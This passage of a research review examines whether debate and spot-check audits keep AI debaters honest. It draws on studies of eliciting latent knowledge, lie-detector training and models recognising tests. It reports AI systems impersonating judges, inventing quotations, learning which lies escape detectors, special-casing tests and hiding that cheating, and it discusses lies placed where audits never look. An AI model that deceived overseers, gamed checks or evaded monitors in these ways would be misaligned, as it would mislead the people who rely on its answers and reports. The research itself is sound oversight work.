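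Both studies used models that are now several generations old. In 2023, GPT-4 defended wrong answers so badly that judges saw through it 87% of the time when it was the only adviser, compared with 60% for human advisers. Both studies also relied on a text that the judge couldn't see. In the 2024 paper's tests without such a text, GPT-4 debates gave worse results than simpler methods on nine of ten standard benchmarks. Later work partly explains when debate helps. According to Kenton and colleagues' summary, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found that debate without training helps only when the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

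### Disputed and unfamiliar claims

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* tested debate on real disputes, such as whether homemade cloth masks protect less well than surgical ones. The judges were 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half sceptical. The debaters were copies of GPT-4o with reference sources to cite. Across 448 debates, the judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% before the debate to 70.1% after it. Across 448 consultancies, it fell from 61.4% to 60.0%.

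In consultancies, where judges heard only one side, those who started with the right answer kept it only 49% of the time if the adviser argued against it. Judges with mainstream views switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 23% of consultancies but only 9% of debates. Hearing an opponent therefore protected judges considerably, but the wrong side still won three debates in ten.

The wrong side did better in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, published in October 2026. Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known scientific and technological developments before people with no expertise in them. The five experiments had 507 participants, who each judged one debate. About half began with a false general belief about the topic, such as that supersonic aircraft had never existed. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser produced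 no improvement. The researchers also asked some judges about a related question that the debate hadn't covered. Accuracy on that question rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, a difference well within what chance could produce.

If these verdicts had been training rewards, debaters with the wrong answer would have won about 42% of the time. Yet an encyclopedia could settle many of the disputes. The rules required debaters to argue consistently with their general position, so one might have had to claim that supersonic aircraft never flew. A spot-check would expose that claim even if the judge believed it. Audits probably help most in debates like these, where good evidence exists but the judge doesn't know it. It is harder to say how often they would have caught a false claim, because both studies measured the judges' answers and confidence rather than the accuracy of each claim.

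Results with AI judges were mixed. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from about 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop just short of statistical significance. Both models were more accurate before the debate than people were after it, so they had less to gain. Panels of AI judges didn't reliably help. When the panel members were similar, judges in the minority were more likely to abandon a right answer than to correct a wrong one. Diverse panels showed the opposite pattern.

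These results matter for audits because training requires verdicts on many thousands of debates, and developers will probably get most of those verdicts from AI judges. If those judges benefit little from an opponent's rebuttals, auditors have to catch more of the false claims.

### Positions that contradict a model's own answers

A debater that defends a wrong answer may not be lying, because it may believe the answer is right. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) tried to separate lies from honest mistakes by recording models' views beforehand. They asked four models 300 subjective questions, mostly moral dilemmas, five times each, and then repeated the questions in different words. They kept the 145 questions on which every model's answer stayed the same after the rewording, so a model's "belief" in this study means only a stable answer.

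Before some debates, a model read a description of a judge who was likely to disagree with it, then chose which side to defend. Models tended to pick the judge's presumed side over their own. In the debates, they were more persuasive when defending positions that matched their earlier answers. But when GPT-5-chat compared pairs of arguments by the same model, it rated the ones that contradicted the model's earlier answers as better, particularly for clarity and relevance.

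Of the last two results, the first supports the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, although the "lies" were opinions. The second points to a risk for auditors who choose which claims to check by how weak they look, since a model may argue most clearly for positions it wouldn't otherwise take.

The choice of sides is also a simple example of models adapting to whoever will assess them, without being trained to do so. The judge described to them was fictional, and the model that judged the debates had instructions to stay objective. But no evidence can settle a moral dilemma, so a spot-check would have nothing to verify. The study therefore can't show whether models would slant factual claims in the same way.

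### What debaters learned when winning was the reward

Kenton and colleagues did train their debaters, and their experiment shows most clearly what happens when a false claim is penalised only if the judge notices it. The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong high-school students. One model played both the solver and the critic. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, could solve about two thirds of the problems on its own. It gave eight separate verdicts on each solution, and the solver's reward was the share of verdicts in its favour. The critic's reward was the remaining share.

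Without a critic, the solver learned to insert passages that impersonated the judge or a critic. About 90% of its solutions contained such passages when training was 30% complete, and nearly all did by the 60% mark. The judge's assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

The solver didn't develop these tricks when it trained with a critic, although it still took shortcuts. Debate closed about 45% of the gap in peak accuracy between training without a critic and training on the true answers. Kenton and colleagues care more that accuracy stayed near its peak, because a developer without the true answers can't tell when to stop training.

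The critic's behaviour was less encouraging. Early in training, it often conceded that a solution was right, but later it rarely did. Its instructions were to confirm correct solutions in some runs and to make the strongest case against every solution in others, but it ended up behaving the same way in both. It pointed out steps that the solver had skipped, but it also quibbled over wording, for instance about whether a problem's numbers had to be real.

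Word limits stopped the critic from winning almost every debate through sheer length. The researchers set limits of 50, 100 or 150 words and reduced the critic's reward in proportion to any excess, even when it won. This small penalty, separate from the verdict, restrained the critic, but it applied to every critique, so there were no unchecked ones to exploit. The limits also left the critic less room to explain subtle errors.

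#### Lies that the judge could have checked

In another set of runs, the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than fifty words. The critic then relied mostly on bluffs. It routinely made up direct quotations or falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem, and it easily swayed the judge. These lies succeeded because nobody checked them, though they should have been easy to check, since the judge had both the problem and the solution. An exact-match program like the one from 2024 would have flagged the invented quotations.

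Letting the solver reply made up for much of the judge's weakness, raising the solver's accuracy nearly to the level it reached under the normal judge without a reply. But the replies fell short of honest argument, as the solver learned to use capital letters and accusations against the critic.

Kenton and colleagues also instructed a critic to mislead the weakened judge. The critic invented arithmetic errors, and training didn't stop it from doing so. The judge performed worse as a result, yet the solver's accuracy improved about as much as it did with an ordinary critic. This is good evidence that auditing individual claims can reveal false ones that a developer would miss by tracking only the accuracy of final answers.

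A further test looked at whether the critic could learn to argue for the truth. It learned to classify solutions well when rewarded for correct classifications, but improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. Kenton and colleagues suspect the judge was too stubborn or inconsistent. A critic that knows a solution is wrong may therefore still fail to persuade a judge, whereas an auditor with its own evidence doesn't have to persuade anyone.

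#### A similar experiment with a worse result

Wells and colleagues (2026) also trained a solver and a critic on mathematics problems under a weaker AI judge. According to Kenton and colleagues, the solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious critiques, and reward hacking got worse.

Kenton and colleagues point to differences in the setup. Wells and colleagues used Qwen3-30B-A3B, which could already solve most of their easier problems, and limited its reasoning to 768 tokens. A critic with little room to improve at mathematics may gain more from learning to fool the judge. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it by changing only the difficulty of the problems.

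The two results may also differ less than they appear to. Kenton and colleagues' own critic won with bad arguments when it had no word limit, and with invented ones when the judge was weak. Debate reduced reward hacking in their main experiment because they had found conditions in which bad critiques rarely worked. Future experiments could usefully test whether penalties for false critiques would make those conditions easier to find.

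### An experiment that varies the checks

None of the experiments above varied the chance that somebody would check a given claim. The quotation check covered every tagged quotation, and the training experiments had no factual check apart from the verdict. So these experiments can't show whether a debater would move its lies to the unchecked claims if an auditor checked only some claims.

A cheap first test could combine the 2024 quotation check with Kenton and colleagues' weakened judge. A program would compare the critic's quotations with the problem and the solution and deduct a fixed penalty for each invented one. In some training runs, it would check a random fifth of all quotations. In others, it would check two fifths of the quotations about geometry problems and none about algebra, or the reverse. Afterwards, the researchers would run the program on every quotation without changing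 any rewards.

If the critic kept inventing quotations mainly in the unchecked subject, it would have learned the audit rule. It might instead stop inventing quotations and falsely claim more often that the solver had misread the problem. The critic would then have switched to lies that the auditor couldn't check by looking for an exact match.

Testing claims in a debater's own words is harder, but short stories are a good source because an auditor can use the text to settle many claims that the judge can't. Suppose the auditor distinguishes claims about what characters do from claims about what they say. After each debate, someone other than the debaters divides the transcript into claims, and the auditor draws a sample to check. Suppose also that a false claim adds 0.3 to a debater's reward, the penalty for a caught one is 2, and checking a false claim always exposes it. A fully adapted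 debater should then behave as follows.

| Audit rule | Checks on what characters do | Checks on what characters say | Where lying still pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 0% | 0% | Both kinds of claim |
| Uniform | 20% | 20% | Neither kind |
| Concentrated | 40% | 0% | What characters say |
| Concentrated with a floor | 30% | 10% | What characters say |

The last three rules need the same number of checks if debaters make equal numbers of each kind of claim. Half of the training runs should swap the two middle columns, in case one kind of lie is more useful than the other. The floor fails in this example because its average penalty is only 0.2. A penalty above 3 would make the floor work, but nobody knows in advance how much a lie is worth, so the experiment should try several penalties.

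The most informative comparison is how often debaters make false claims about what characters say when the concentrated rule applies and when there are no checks. If there are more false claims under the concentrated rule, the checks have moved some of the lying to unchecked claims. If the numbers are equal, the checks have stopped lies only in the claims they cover. If there are fewer, the checks have also made debaters more honest in unchecked claims. The researchers should count false claims per debate as well as the share of claims that are false, because a debater can lower the share by adding true but trivial claims. They should also record which side made each false claim and whether it left out a passage that would have undermined its case.

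For the usual 80% chance of detecting a rise in false claims from 20% to 25%, researchers would need about 1,100 unchecked claims under each rule, or only a few hundred debates. Training would cost more than running the debates. All the claims from one trained model reflect the same learned habits, so researchers would need to train several models under each rule to separate the effect of the checks from luck.

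Finding no displacement could mean either that honesty had carried over or that training was too short for the debater to discover the pattern of checks. To help tell these apart, the researchers could train a debater in a separate run, rewarding it directly for being accurate about what characters do and false about what they say. If it learned this quickly, a failure to exploit the concentrated audit in the main experiment would be more reassuring. If it didn't learn this, the main experiment would need a more obvious cue or a longer training run.

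## Training experiments: does honesty on checked answers carry over to unchecked ones?

Penalties for false claims might teach a debater to say only what it believes, or only what an auditor would accept. The debater would behave the same way on checked claims in either case, but if it has only learned to satisfy auditors, it could still lie on unchecked ones. Most research on this problem has used single models that answer questions rather than debaters.

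### Two models with the same score

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, used an imaginary vault that protects a diamond to explain the problem. An AI runs the vault's machinery, which is too complicated for the owners to follow, and predicts what the camera will show. Some of its plans would keep the diamond safe, but others would replace it with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the footage would look just as good. The AI has to take the tampering into account to predict the footage correctly, so in some sense it has information about the tampering. The owners therefore train a "reporter", an extra part of the model that answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room.

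They can only train the reporter on cases simple enough for people to know the answer. Two different kinds of reporter would score equally well on those cases. A "direct translator" reports what the AI has worked out about the diamond. A "human simulator" predicts what a person watching the footage would believe and reports that. When a thief leaves a perfect fake, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone and the human simulator answers that it is safe.

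In the kidney-drug debate, the counterpart of the human simulator is a debater that predicts what an auditor would find. It gives the published dropout rate because an auditor could look it up. For the trial still under way, it predicts that the auditor would find nothing, so it claims whatever helps it win.

Debate makes the problem worse in one way, since unchecked lies can help a debater win. The two reporters only tie, because the owners' training never rewards answers to the hard questions.

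### Which one training is likely to produce

Training that favours simple models might favour the direct translator, which answers honestly. The human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason, while the direct translator only needs to know how the AI represents each thing people ask about. But Christiano and colleagues point out that translation could become very complicated if the AI's picture of the world differs greatly from ours. If the AI represents the world as atoms, the translator would need long rules to determine whether "the diamond is in the room" is true, while the model of human reasoning wouldn't have to grow.

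A penalty on computation might similarly favour the direct translator. The AI has already worked out what happened to the diamond, so a direct translator can reuse that work, whereas a human simulator has to infer from the footage what a person would believe. The penalty fails if the training cases are so easy that simulating a person takes little computation, although Christiano and colleagues found this idea more hopeful than most of their others.

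Developers could also compare answers across related cases. A human simulator would report tampering when it was visible and deny it in an almost identical case where it was hidden. This inconsistency might expose it, but a dishonest reporter could learn to keep its answers consistent. A dishonest reporter could also earn a reward meant for answers that are harder to predict. According to the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, it could use the AI's internal state as a source of randomness to pick any story that fits the footage.

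When people mislabel a training case, the human simulator reproduces their mistake and scores better than the translator. Similarly, if the auditor's database lists the wrong rate of side effects, a spot-check penalises a debater that gives the correct rate but not one that repeats the error. If an honest debater and one that predicts auditors would otherwise score equally, a small rate of these false alarms could give the second a higher score.

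Better evidence lets people check more answers, but some remain out of reach. Christiano and colleagues considered letting a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then supply the true answers. An auditor who holds private answers does much the same. This would defeat a reporter that simulates an ordinary observer, but not one that simulates the best-informed person who could have supplied the answer. They likewise concluded that even if debaters helped people understand far more, an AI might still know things that people couldn't learn with reasonable effort.

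These arguments don't show that training usually produces human simulators. Christiano and colleagues wanted a method that works in the worst case, so they rejected a proposal as soon as they could describe one plausible way for it to fail.

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved that no feedback-based training that depends only on behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, even if all the feedback is correct. In one of their examples, an AI answers questions about the weather from measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind. Its developers can check its answers about those measurements, but they have no record of whether the sun was shining. An agent that gives the answers its evaluators would mark as true does as well in training as one that reports its beliefs.

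The theorem rules out guaranteed success but not a high probability of it, so experiments still matter. It also doesn't rule out methods that look inside the model.

### Training with a lie detector

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, used such a method to decide which answers to review carefully. Their dataset, DolusChat, contains about 65,000 conversations in which an AI assistant has some sensitive information and a user asks about it. Each comes with a truthful and a deceptive reply. In one, a finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened with an app's recommendations. The assistant has records of the app recommending unsuitable content to children, but in the deceptive reply it denies any incident. A reply counts as deceptive only if the conversation's background information directly contradicts it.

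The detector was a simple statistical classifier that read the model's internal activity. The researchers trained it on 5% of the data and used it to label most of the rest. When it flagged a reply, a simulated expert reviewed the reply and preferred the truth. Otherwise, a simulated cheap reviewer preferred the lie. A truthful reply was worth 1, a missed lie 2, and a flagged lie −1.

This detector works like a report-dependent audit rule, because what the model writes affects whether an expert reviews it. Let $d$ be the share of lies that the detector flags. A model that can't tell which lies will escape earns on average

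$$2(1-d)-d = 2-3d$$

from lying, compared with 1 from telling the truth. Lying then pays only if the detector flags less than a third of lies, so even a detector that flags 40% should be enough to make such a model honest.

After training with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lied in more than 85% of its replies when the detector's sensitivity was below roughly 70 or 75%. It lied 93% of the time when the detector caught 57% of the lies in the dataset, and 8% of the time when the detector caught 95%. The dishonest models' lies almost always escaped the detector used in training, so these models had learned to distinguish the kinds of lie that led to a review from the kinds that didn't. They are closer to an audit-aware debater than anything in the debate experiments.

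The sudden change around the threshold matters more than its exact value, which depends on the reward model (the model that predicts reviewers' preferences during training). A better learner can exploit rarer gaps in the checks, so with a more accurate reward model, the detector had to catch about 75% of lies instead of about 60% before honesty prevailed.

#### Exploration and staying close to an honest model

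How often the model lied after training depended heavily on how freely it could experiment. GRPO has the model write eight replies to each question and reinforces those that score best, so it can discover which lies go unnoticed. Cundy and Gleave also tried DPO, which learns from a fixed set of better and worse replies written in advance. With realistic detectors, models trained with DPO lied less than 25% of the time. When the detector caught 82% of lies, the trained model lied in 15% of its replies. The original model lied in about 22%, often when the background information said that someone was forcing it to lie or when the lie was harmless.

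Developers usually also penalise a model for drifting too far from a reference model (KL regularisation). With GRPO and a detector that caught about 70% of lies, a strong penalty brought deception close to zero, while a weak one let undetected lies reach about 90% of replies. The penalty made much less difference with a detector that caught about 90% of lies.

Some of the honesty in these experiments therefore came from the starting model. A debate developer who sees few lies in unchecked claims after a short or tightly restrained training run should be careful about crediting the audits, because longer training with a weaker restraint might produce many more lies.

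#### Random reviews and reviews that follow the detector

Cundy and Gleave calculated how their detector compares with random spot-checks. If 10% of 120,000 replies are lies and a cheaply trained detector catches 80% of the lies, training the detector and reviewing everything it flags takes about 18,000 expert reviews. A lie then earns −0.4 on average. If experts instead review the same number of replies at random, they catch only 15% of the lies, and a lie earns about 1.5, which is more than a truthful reply does.

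The detector looks far better, but the calculation assumes that the model doesn't adapt to it, and models trained with weak detectors did adapt. Random reviews give a model nothing to adapt to. They could also work without more reviewing if the penalty were heavier. If the penalty for a caught lie were 5 instead of 1, lying would earn slightly less than telling the truth, even with a 15% chance of review. An auditor could also combine the two methods by using a detector to find likely lies and keeping a minimum audit rate for claims it doesn't flag.

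### Do larger models find the gaps more easily?

Cundy and Gleave worried that larger models might need only a few examples to learn which lies escape detection. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues tested this in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) by repeating the experiment on Llama models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters and Qwen models with up to 32 billion. They adjusted the penalty for drifting so that models of different sizes could change by about the same amount.

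Encouragingly, undetected lies fell from 34% of replies for the smallest Llama model to 14% for the largest when the detector caught 99% of the lies in the dataset. However, the researchers trained the largest model only once, and the improvement with size was clear only for detectors that caught at least 80% of lies. The 34% and 14% figures exclude lies that a fixed version of the detector flagged after training, so they aren't comparable with Cundy and Gleave's totals.

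With detectors that caught 80% of lies or fewer, the reward models of larger models favoured undetected lies more strongly than those of smaller models. But larger models were also more honest just before reinforcement learning began, which made up for this. In most comparisons, a model's dishonesty before reinforcement learning and its reward model's preference for undetected lies predicted the final result about equally well. Whether the trend continues for debaters may depend on whether their developers keep them close to an honest starting point.

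False alarms became a serious problem when the detector's training data differed from the replies it judged. One detector was trained on other models' replies and set to catch nearly all lies. When tested on the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, it wrongly flagged more than half of the truthful replies. An auditor who trained a detector on debates about cancer trials could face the same problem when using it on debates about rare diseases.

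Hollinsworth and colleagues also tried penalising every flagged reply without an expert review. This worked about as well as the original method, even in a test where the false-alarm rate reached roughly 50%. Cundy and Gleave had earlier seen lying increase with the most sensitive detectors in preliminary runs of the same approach. The result from Hollinsworth and colleagues also may not hold for debate. Their training data always paired a truthful reply with a deceptive one, so a false alarm mattered only through its effect on the comparison between the two. Under a spot-check penalty, each false alarm directly lowers an honest debater's reward.

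Anyone with the full background information could have recognised the lies in these two studies, so the studies are evidence about checkable claims when checks follow a predictable rule, not about uncheckable ones.

### Telling models that someone may catch them

People sometimes behave better as soon as they hear about an audit. Cundy and Gleave mention an early demonstration by Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn in which GPT-4, playing a stock trader, hid the reason for an insider trade from its supervisor. Several studies from 2026 looked at how models respond to monitoring or punishment.

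Ghosh (2026), in *Truthgate*, gave coding agents programming tasks in which one test expected a wrong answer, so an agent could pass only by cheating, with a special case written for that test. Claude Sonnet 5.5 cheated on 22 of 60 such tasks. Ghosh then added one sentence to the model's instructions and ran the same tasks again.

| Added sentence | Cheats on 60 tasks |
|---|---|
| None | 22 |
| An AI reviewer will read the transcript | 8 |
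| A person will review the work | 6 |
| The session is recorded | 6 |
| Do not write special cases for tests | 1 |

The notices greatly reduced cheating, and the agent passed as many ordinary tasks as before. But the most effective sentence didn't mention detection, so the notices may have worked partly by reminding the agent what its users wanted. If so, a debater's response to an audit notice would be weak evidence of how it would respond to the audits themselves, especially after training that rewarded it for winning.

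Ghosh also looked for displacement by giving the agent a second way to run commands, which the instructions falsely described as unrecorded. None of the four remaining cheats used it, but four is too few to be reassuring. Even if half of all cheats moved to the supposedly unrecorded channel, there would be about a one in sixteen chance that none of the four used it.

A further result suggests that auditors could supplement spot-checks with a simple step, asking debaters after the verdict which of their claims lacked support. In an earlier part of the study, Sonnet and two other Claude models cheated 55 times. When Ghosh asked for a final report, the agents disclosed the special case every time. Without that request, Sonnet and Claude Opus 5.5 had mentioned none of their 52 cheats. However, these agents had no penalty to fear from an admission, unlike a debater who is fined for each false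 claim.

Models also differ in how much they respond to visible punishment. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) measured deception in games where punishment was transparent, hidden or anonymous. Claude deceived in none of the transparent games, 0.6% of the hidden ones and 2.0% of the anonymous ones. Grok's rates, in the same order, were zero, 2.6% and 4.3%. Qwen's rate was about 21% under both transparent and anonymous punishment, while DeepSeek never deceived. Less visibility didn't always mean more deception. Gemini deceived least when punishment was transparent, but more when it was hidden than when it was anonymous.

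Monitoring can also reduce the benefit of deception without stopping it. In the negotiations in *Thinking Out Loud* (2026), AI sellers got higher prices when no deception monitor was present. But even with a monitor, every seller model concealed a known transmission fault when the fault threatened its goal.

None of these experiments gave models a numerical probability that a lie would be exposed, such as 5% or 50%, so they can't show whether lying declines steadily as the stated risk grows or stops at some threshold. A debate experiment could test this without training the models, by stating different audit probabilities and checking every claim afterwards. Training would still be needed to find out what models do when their experience contradicts the stated probability.

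### When honesty carries over

Developers hope that honesty about easy questions becomes a general habit. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) tested one version of this by training models to admit when they had just given a false answer, then checking whether they would also admit to hidden objectives. They did, but only under certain conditions.

Most of the carry-over disappeared when the researchers inserted false answers into the conversation and trained the model to admit those instead of its own. Part of it returned when they instructed the model to give false answers, which made the inserted errors more like its own. For debate, this suggests that penalizing a debater for its own false claims may teach it more than examples of other debaters' lies would.

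In another comparison directly relevant to spot-checks, the researchers used hard questions that the model consistently got wrong. They trained some models to admit errors as judged by the true answer, and others as judged by what the model believed. Training on the true answer largely eliminated the carry-over, while training on the model's belief restored much of it. This may be because a model can't learn to report its beliefs from feedback that contradicts them.

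Spot-checks compare claims with evidence, so they resemble the less successful method when the debater makes an honest mistake. If the debater is often penalised for claims it believed, it may learn to predict what is in the auditor's database instead of reporting what it thinks. A developer could reduce this risk by recording the model's stable answers before the debate, as Carro and colleagues did, and penalising false claims more heavily when they contradict those answers. But a debater might eventually learn to give false answers outside the debate too.

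Dishonesty can spread as well. The same paper reports that training a model to give occasional false answers, with no training on admissions, cut its accuracy at admitting errors from 99% to 72%, where guessing would score 50%. A debater rewarded for inventing unpublished results might therefore become less truthful about published ones, which auditors can check. This would make the problem easier to find.

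A debater's honesty on checked claims could carry over to unchecked ones, but rewards for unchecked lies would work against this. The evidence so far doesn't show which effect would be stronger in debate. The lie-detector experiments show that rewards can have the stronger effect when a model explores freely and nothing keeps it near its starting point.

### The safety case based on debate

Developers who want to rely on debate need an argument that covers the answers nobody checks. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outlined one. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Theirs concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company, in a data centre without an outside connection. The main danger they consider is sabotage, such as faking results in a paper. The argument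 makes four claims:

1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game about as well as possible, so neither debater could gain much by changing its strategy.
2. An agent that plays this well gives wrong answers in at most a small share of cases.
3. Further training during deployment keeps the error rate low.
4. In this setting, errors at that rate can't cause unacceptable harm.

The first claim depends on exploration. A debater might avoid certain rewarding strategies so that training never reinforces them, which researchers call exploration hacking. For instance, it might never use a strong counterargument that would help people catch a particular kind of lie. Buhl and colleagues want "exploration guarantees", evidence that the debaters aren't passing up large rewards. One idea is to freeze a debater and train its opponent further. If the frozen debater's reward hardly falls, it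 probably hadn't benefited from an opponent that was holding back. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to get robust guarantees.

The third claim depends on continued training. The developer would use debates to assess every answer and action during deployment, and would regularly retrain the agent on the results. A research paper would also have to pass several separate debates before anyone used it. This guards against an agent that behaves well in training and changes afterwards, as long as a few errors between updates do little damage.

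### A debater that errs only in unchecked claims

A debater that lies only where no judge or auditor could catch it passes up no reward, so an exploration guarantee wouldn't expose it. Further exploration might even help it find more lies that escape detection. Buhl and colleagues recognise that exploration is much less useful when the reward is unreliable, which reconciles their position with that of Cundy and Gleave, who recommend less exploration. A developer should want thorough exploration only after closing the gaps in the checks.

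The debater could also satisfy the limit on errors. If judges can't assess 2% of questions and the debater gives wrong answers to half of those, its overall error rate is 1%. Retraining wouldn't correct those errors, since it uses the same judges and kind of reward. Requiring a paper to pass ten debates instead of one wouldn't catch a false claim that none of the ten could expose.

For the claim about harm, Buhl and colleagues anticipated a system that produces harmful outputs only where the reward can't detect them, so they treat every remaining error as if it were the worst possible. The developer then has to show that sabotage takes more bad actions than the agent can manage in one research run, after which the data centre is reset.

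This is a reasonable response, but an average error rate gives less protection than it seems to. Say that a run contains 200 actions, 1% of all actions are bad, and sabotage takes 10. If errors occur independently, the chance of 10 or more in a run is about 1 in 25,000. An agent whose errors depend on the topic could instead behave perfectly in four runs out of five and take 10 bad actions in the fifth, with the same average. Without an assumption about how errors cluster, the share of runs with at least $Z$ bad actions can be as high as

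$$\frac{\varepsilon n}{Z},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the error rate and $n$ the number of actions in a run. Here that is 20%. Bringing it down to 1% would require an error rate of 0.05%. The safety case therefore needs limits on errors within each topic or run, which an auditor could help to establish by reserving random checks for each topic.

Clustering is even more dangerous when a single error can do great harm. Buhl and colleagues say that their argument doesn't cover such settings, partly because retraining would come too late. They suggest that people may misjudge severe errors less often, so the remaining mistakes would be minor. A debater rewarded for winning could make that less likely, since it gains most from unchecked lies that affect the judge's decision.

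*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticizes alignment safety cases more broadly because they tend to justify a system once it exists, whereas established safety engineering uses a safety case throughout a system's life to work out how to reduce hazards. A developer who applied the established practice to debate would start by listing the false claims that could do the most damage and, before training a debater to argue about them, would find out whether any auditor could check them.

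Where no check is possible, the developer could instead try to keep lies from helping a debater win. Buhl and colleagues suggest letting debaters block questions on which people are likely to be biased. A similar rule could let an opponent block any claim that rests on evidence nobody else can inspect. In the drug debate, neither side could then win by citing interim results from the unfinished trial. But the rule might force an honest debater to leave out true and important information. It would also be hard to apply to the question of whether the drug's benefit justifies its risk in older patients, which the judge may have to decide.

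## Observation of current models: can a debater tell an audited episode?

A debater that lies only in unaudited debates has to tell them apart from audited ones. Nobody seems to have measured whether language models can do this, but several groups have measured a related ability, telling a test from real use. Their results cover whether a model recognises a test when asked, whether it remarks on the test without being asked, and whether it behaves differently because it believes it is being tested. Only a change in behaviour would make a debater audit-aware, and the evidence for such changes is more mixed than the evidence that models can recognise tests.

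### Recognising a test when asked

The usual method is to show a model a transcript and ask whether it came from a test. Needham and colleagues did this in 2025 with nine leading models and 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. They scored the models by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random transcript of real use. Guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect score is 1. The best results were 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of AI agents at work, according to *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026).

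Li and colleagues built an updated version with 413 transcripts from tests, including many that developers use in their own safety reports, and 333 from real use. Twelve models read the transcripts and answered up to five either-or questions about each, such as whether somebody would use the response or only score it. Each transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test. AUROC ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model did best in each of the three commercial families. AUROC rose from 0.78 to 0.83 for OpenAI's models and from 0.76 to 0.87 for Google's. The two studies used different transcripts and questions, so the difference between 0.83 and 0.89 doesn't measure progress since 2025.

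Models also respond to features unrelated to testing. Li and colleagues had six models judge real conversations written by each of the six, and every judge found Claude's transcripts the most like real use. Which model wrote a transcript explained about 11% of the variation in scores, when it should have explained none. The difference remained even after the judging model rewrote the last nine messages. An auditor could accidentally leave a similar cue by taking audited questions from one supplier and the rest from another, since the suppliers' styles would differ.

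The wording of the question also mattered. On two benchmarks of realistic work, GPT-5.4 almost never answered that the purpose of the exchange was to measure a model. But when asked where the same transcripts came from, it attributed them to a test at least 89% of the time. These answers don't necessarily contradict each other, because a test can consist of a genuine task, but they make it hard to say what the model "believes".

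Li and colleagues treat their scores as an upper limit on what models would notice without a prompt. That assumes the models answer honestly, which neither Li's team nor earlier researchers have tested. The transcripts of real use also came from public collections, which probably differ from the traffic any one company receives.

### Internal signals and spoken suspicion

A model's internal activity may distinguish tests from real use even if the model never mentions the difference. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) studied this in six models with publicly available weights. They took 16 pairs of prompts from earlier work. The prompts in each pair differed only in wording such as "You are talking to a real user" or "You are talking to an AI evaluator". They averaged the difference in internal activity between the two versions to get a direction,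 then measured how far the activity on new prompts pointed along it. At each model's best layer, this probe distinguished honesty-benchmark prompts from real users' requests with an AUROC above 0.7.

The models seldom said they thought they were in a test. Each wrote three responses to each of 1,000 prompts from the honesty benchmark, and GPT-5.4 searched the responses for signs that the model thought it was being tested. It found none in 93.9% to 99.8% of them, depending on the model. The probe also poorly predicted which responses would contain such signs. The correlation stayed below 0.19, and in four of the six models a random direction predicted them better.

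Heidari and colleagues then pushed the internal activity of four models towards the "evaluator" side while the models were writing. Remarks about testing became more common in at least three of them. On a scale from 0 to 3, the average increase was up to 1.5 points in Qwen3-8B but only about 0.2 points in Olmo3-32B. So the direction can affect what a model says, but the researchers didn't examine whether the models also became more honest.

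Benchmark prompts differ from users' requests in topic, length and style, so such probes can separate the two sets without detecting whether the model took each prompt to be a test. To check a probe properly, researchers need to know which prompts the model treated as tests.

Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained a model to label its answers with a section sign (§) whenever it believes it is in a test. They trained Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 invented documents about a family of AI models that do this. Further training removed most talk of testing from the model's reasoning but kept the sign. When its instructions identified it as a member of that family, the model put the sign on 99.7% of its answers to MMLU, a well-known multiple-choice exam, and on 14.8% of its answers to real users. When the instructions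 also said that this was not a test, the rate fell below 1% on every dataset in the comparison.

The sign appeared in only 5% of answers to HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, so the model mainly responded to exam-like formats. It probably wouldn't have noticed a test that looked like an ordinary debate.

Donnelly and colleagues used the sign to assess methods that read a model's internal activity before it writes an answer. At the point where the methods worked best, the best of ten probes had a median AUROC of 0.66 across four datasets, and the best reading from any other method had 0.72. A probe built from the same 16 pairs that Heidari and colleagues used scored 0.49, no better than chance. The two studies used different models, but the low score makes it doubtful that a probe that separates datasets is detecting what a model believed about each prompt. Auditors therefore can't yet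 rely on such tools to find the debates in which a debater believed it was unobserved.

A model's silence about being tested isn't reliable evidence that it can't tell, either. The UK AI Security Institute compared Claude Opus 4.6 with Opus 4.5, as Donnelly and colleagues report from the Opus 4.6 system card (the safety report that a developer publishes with a new model). When asked after an interaction, Opus 4.6 identified 45.5% of tests, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But unprompted mentions of being in a test fell from 11.0% with Opus 4.5 to 2.3% with Opus 4.6.

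### Anthropic's latest models

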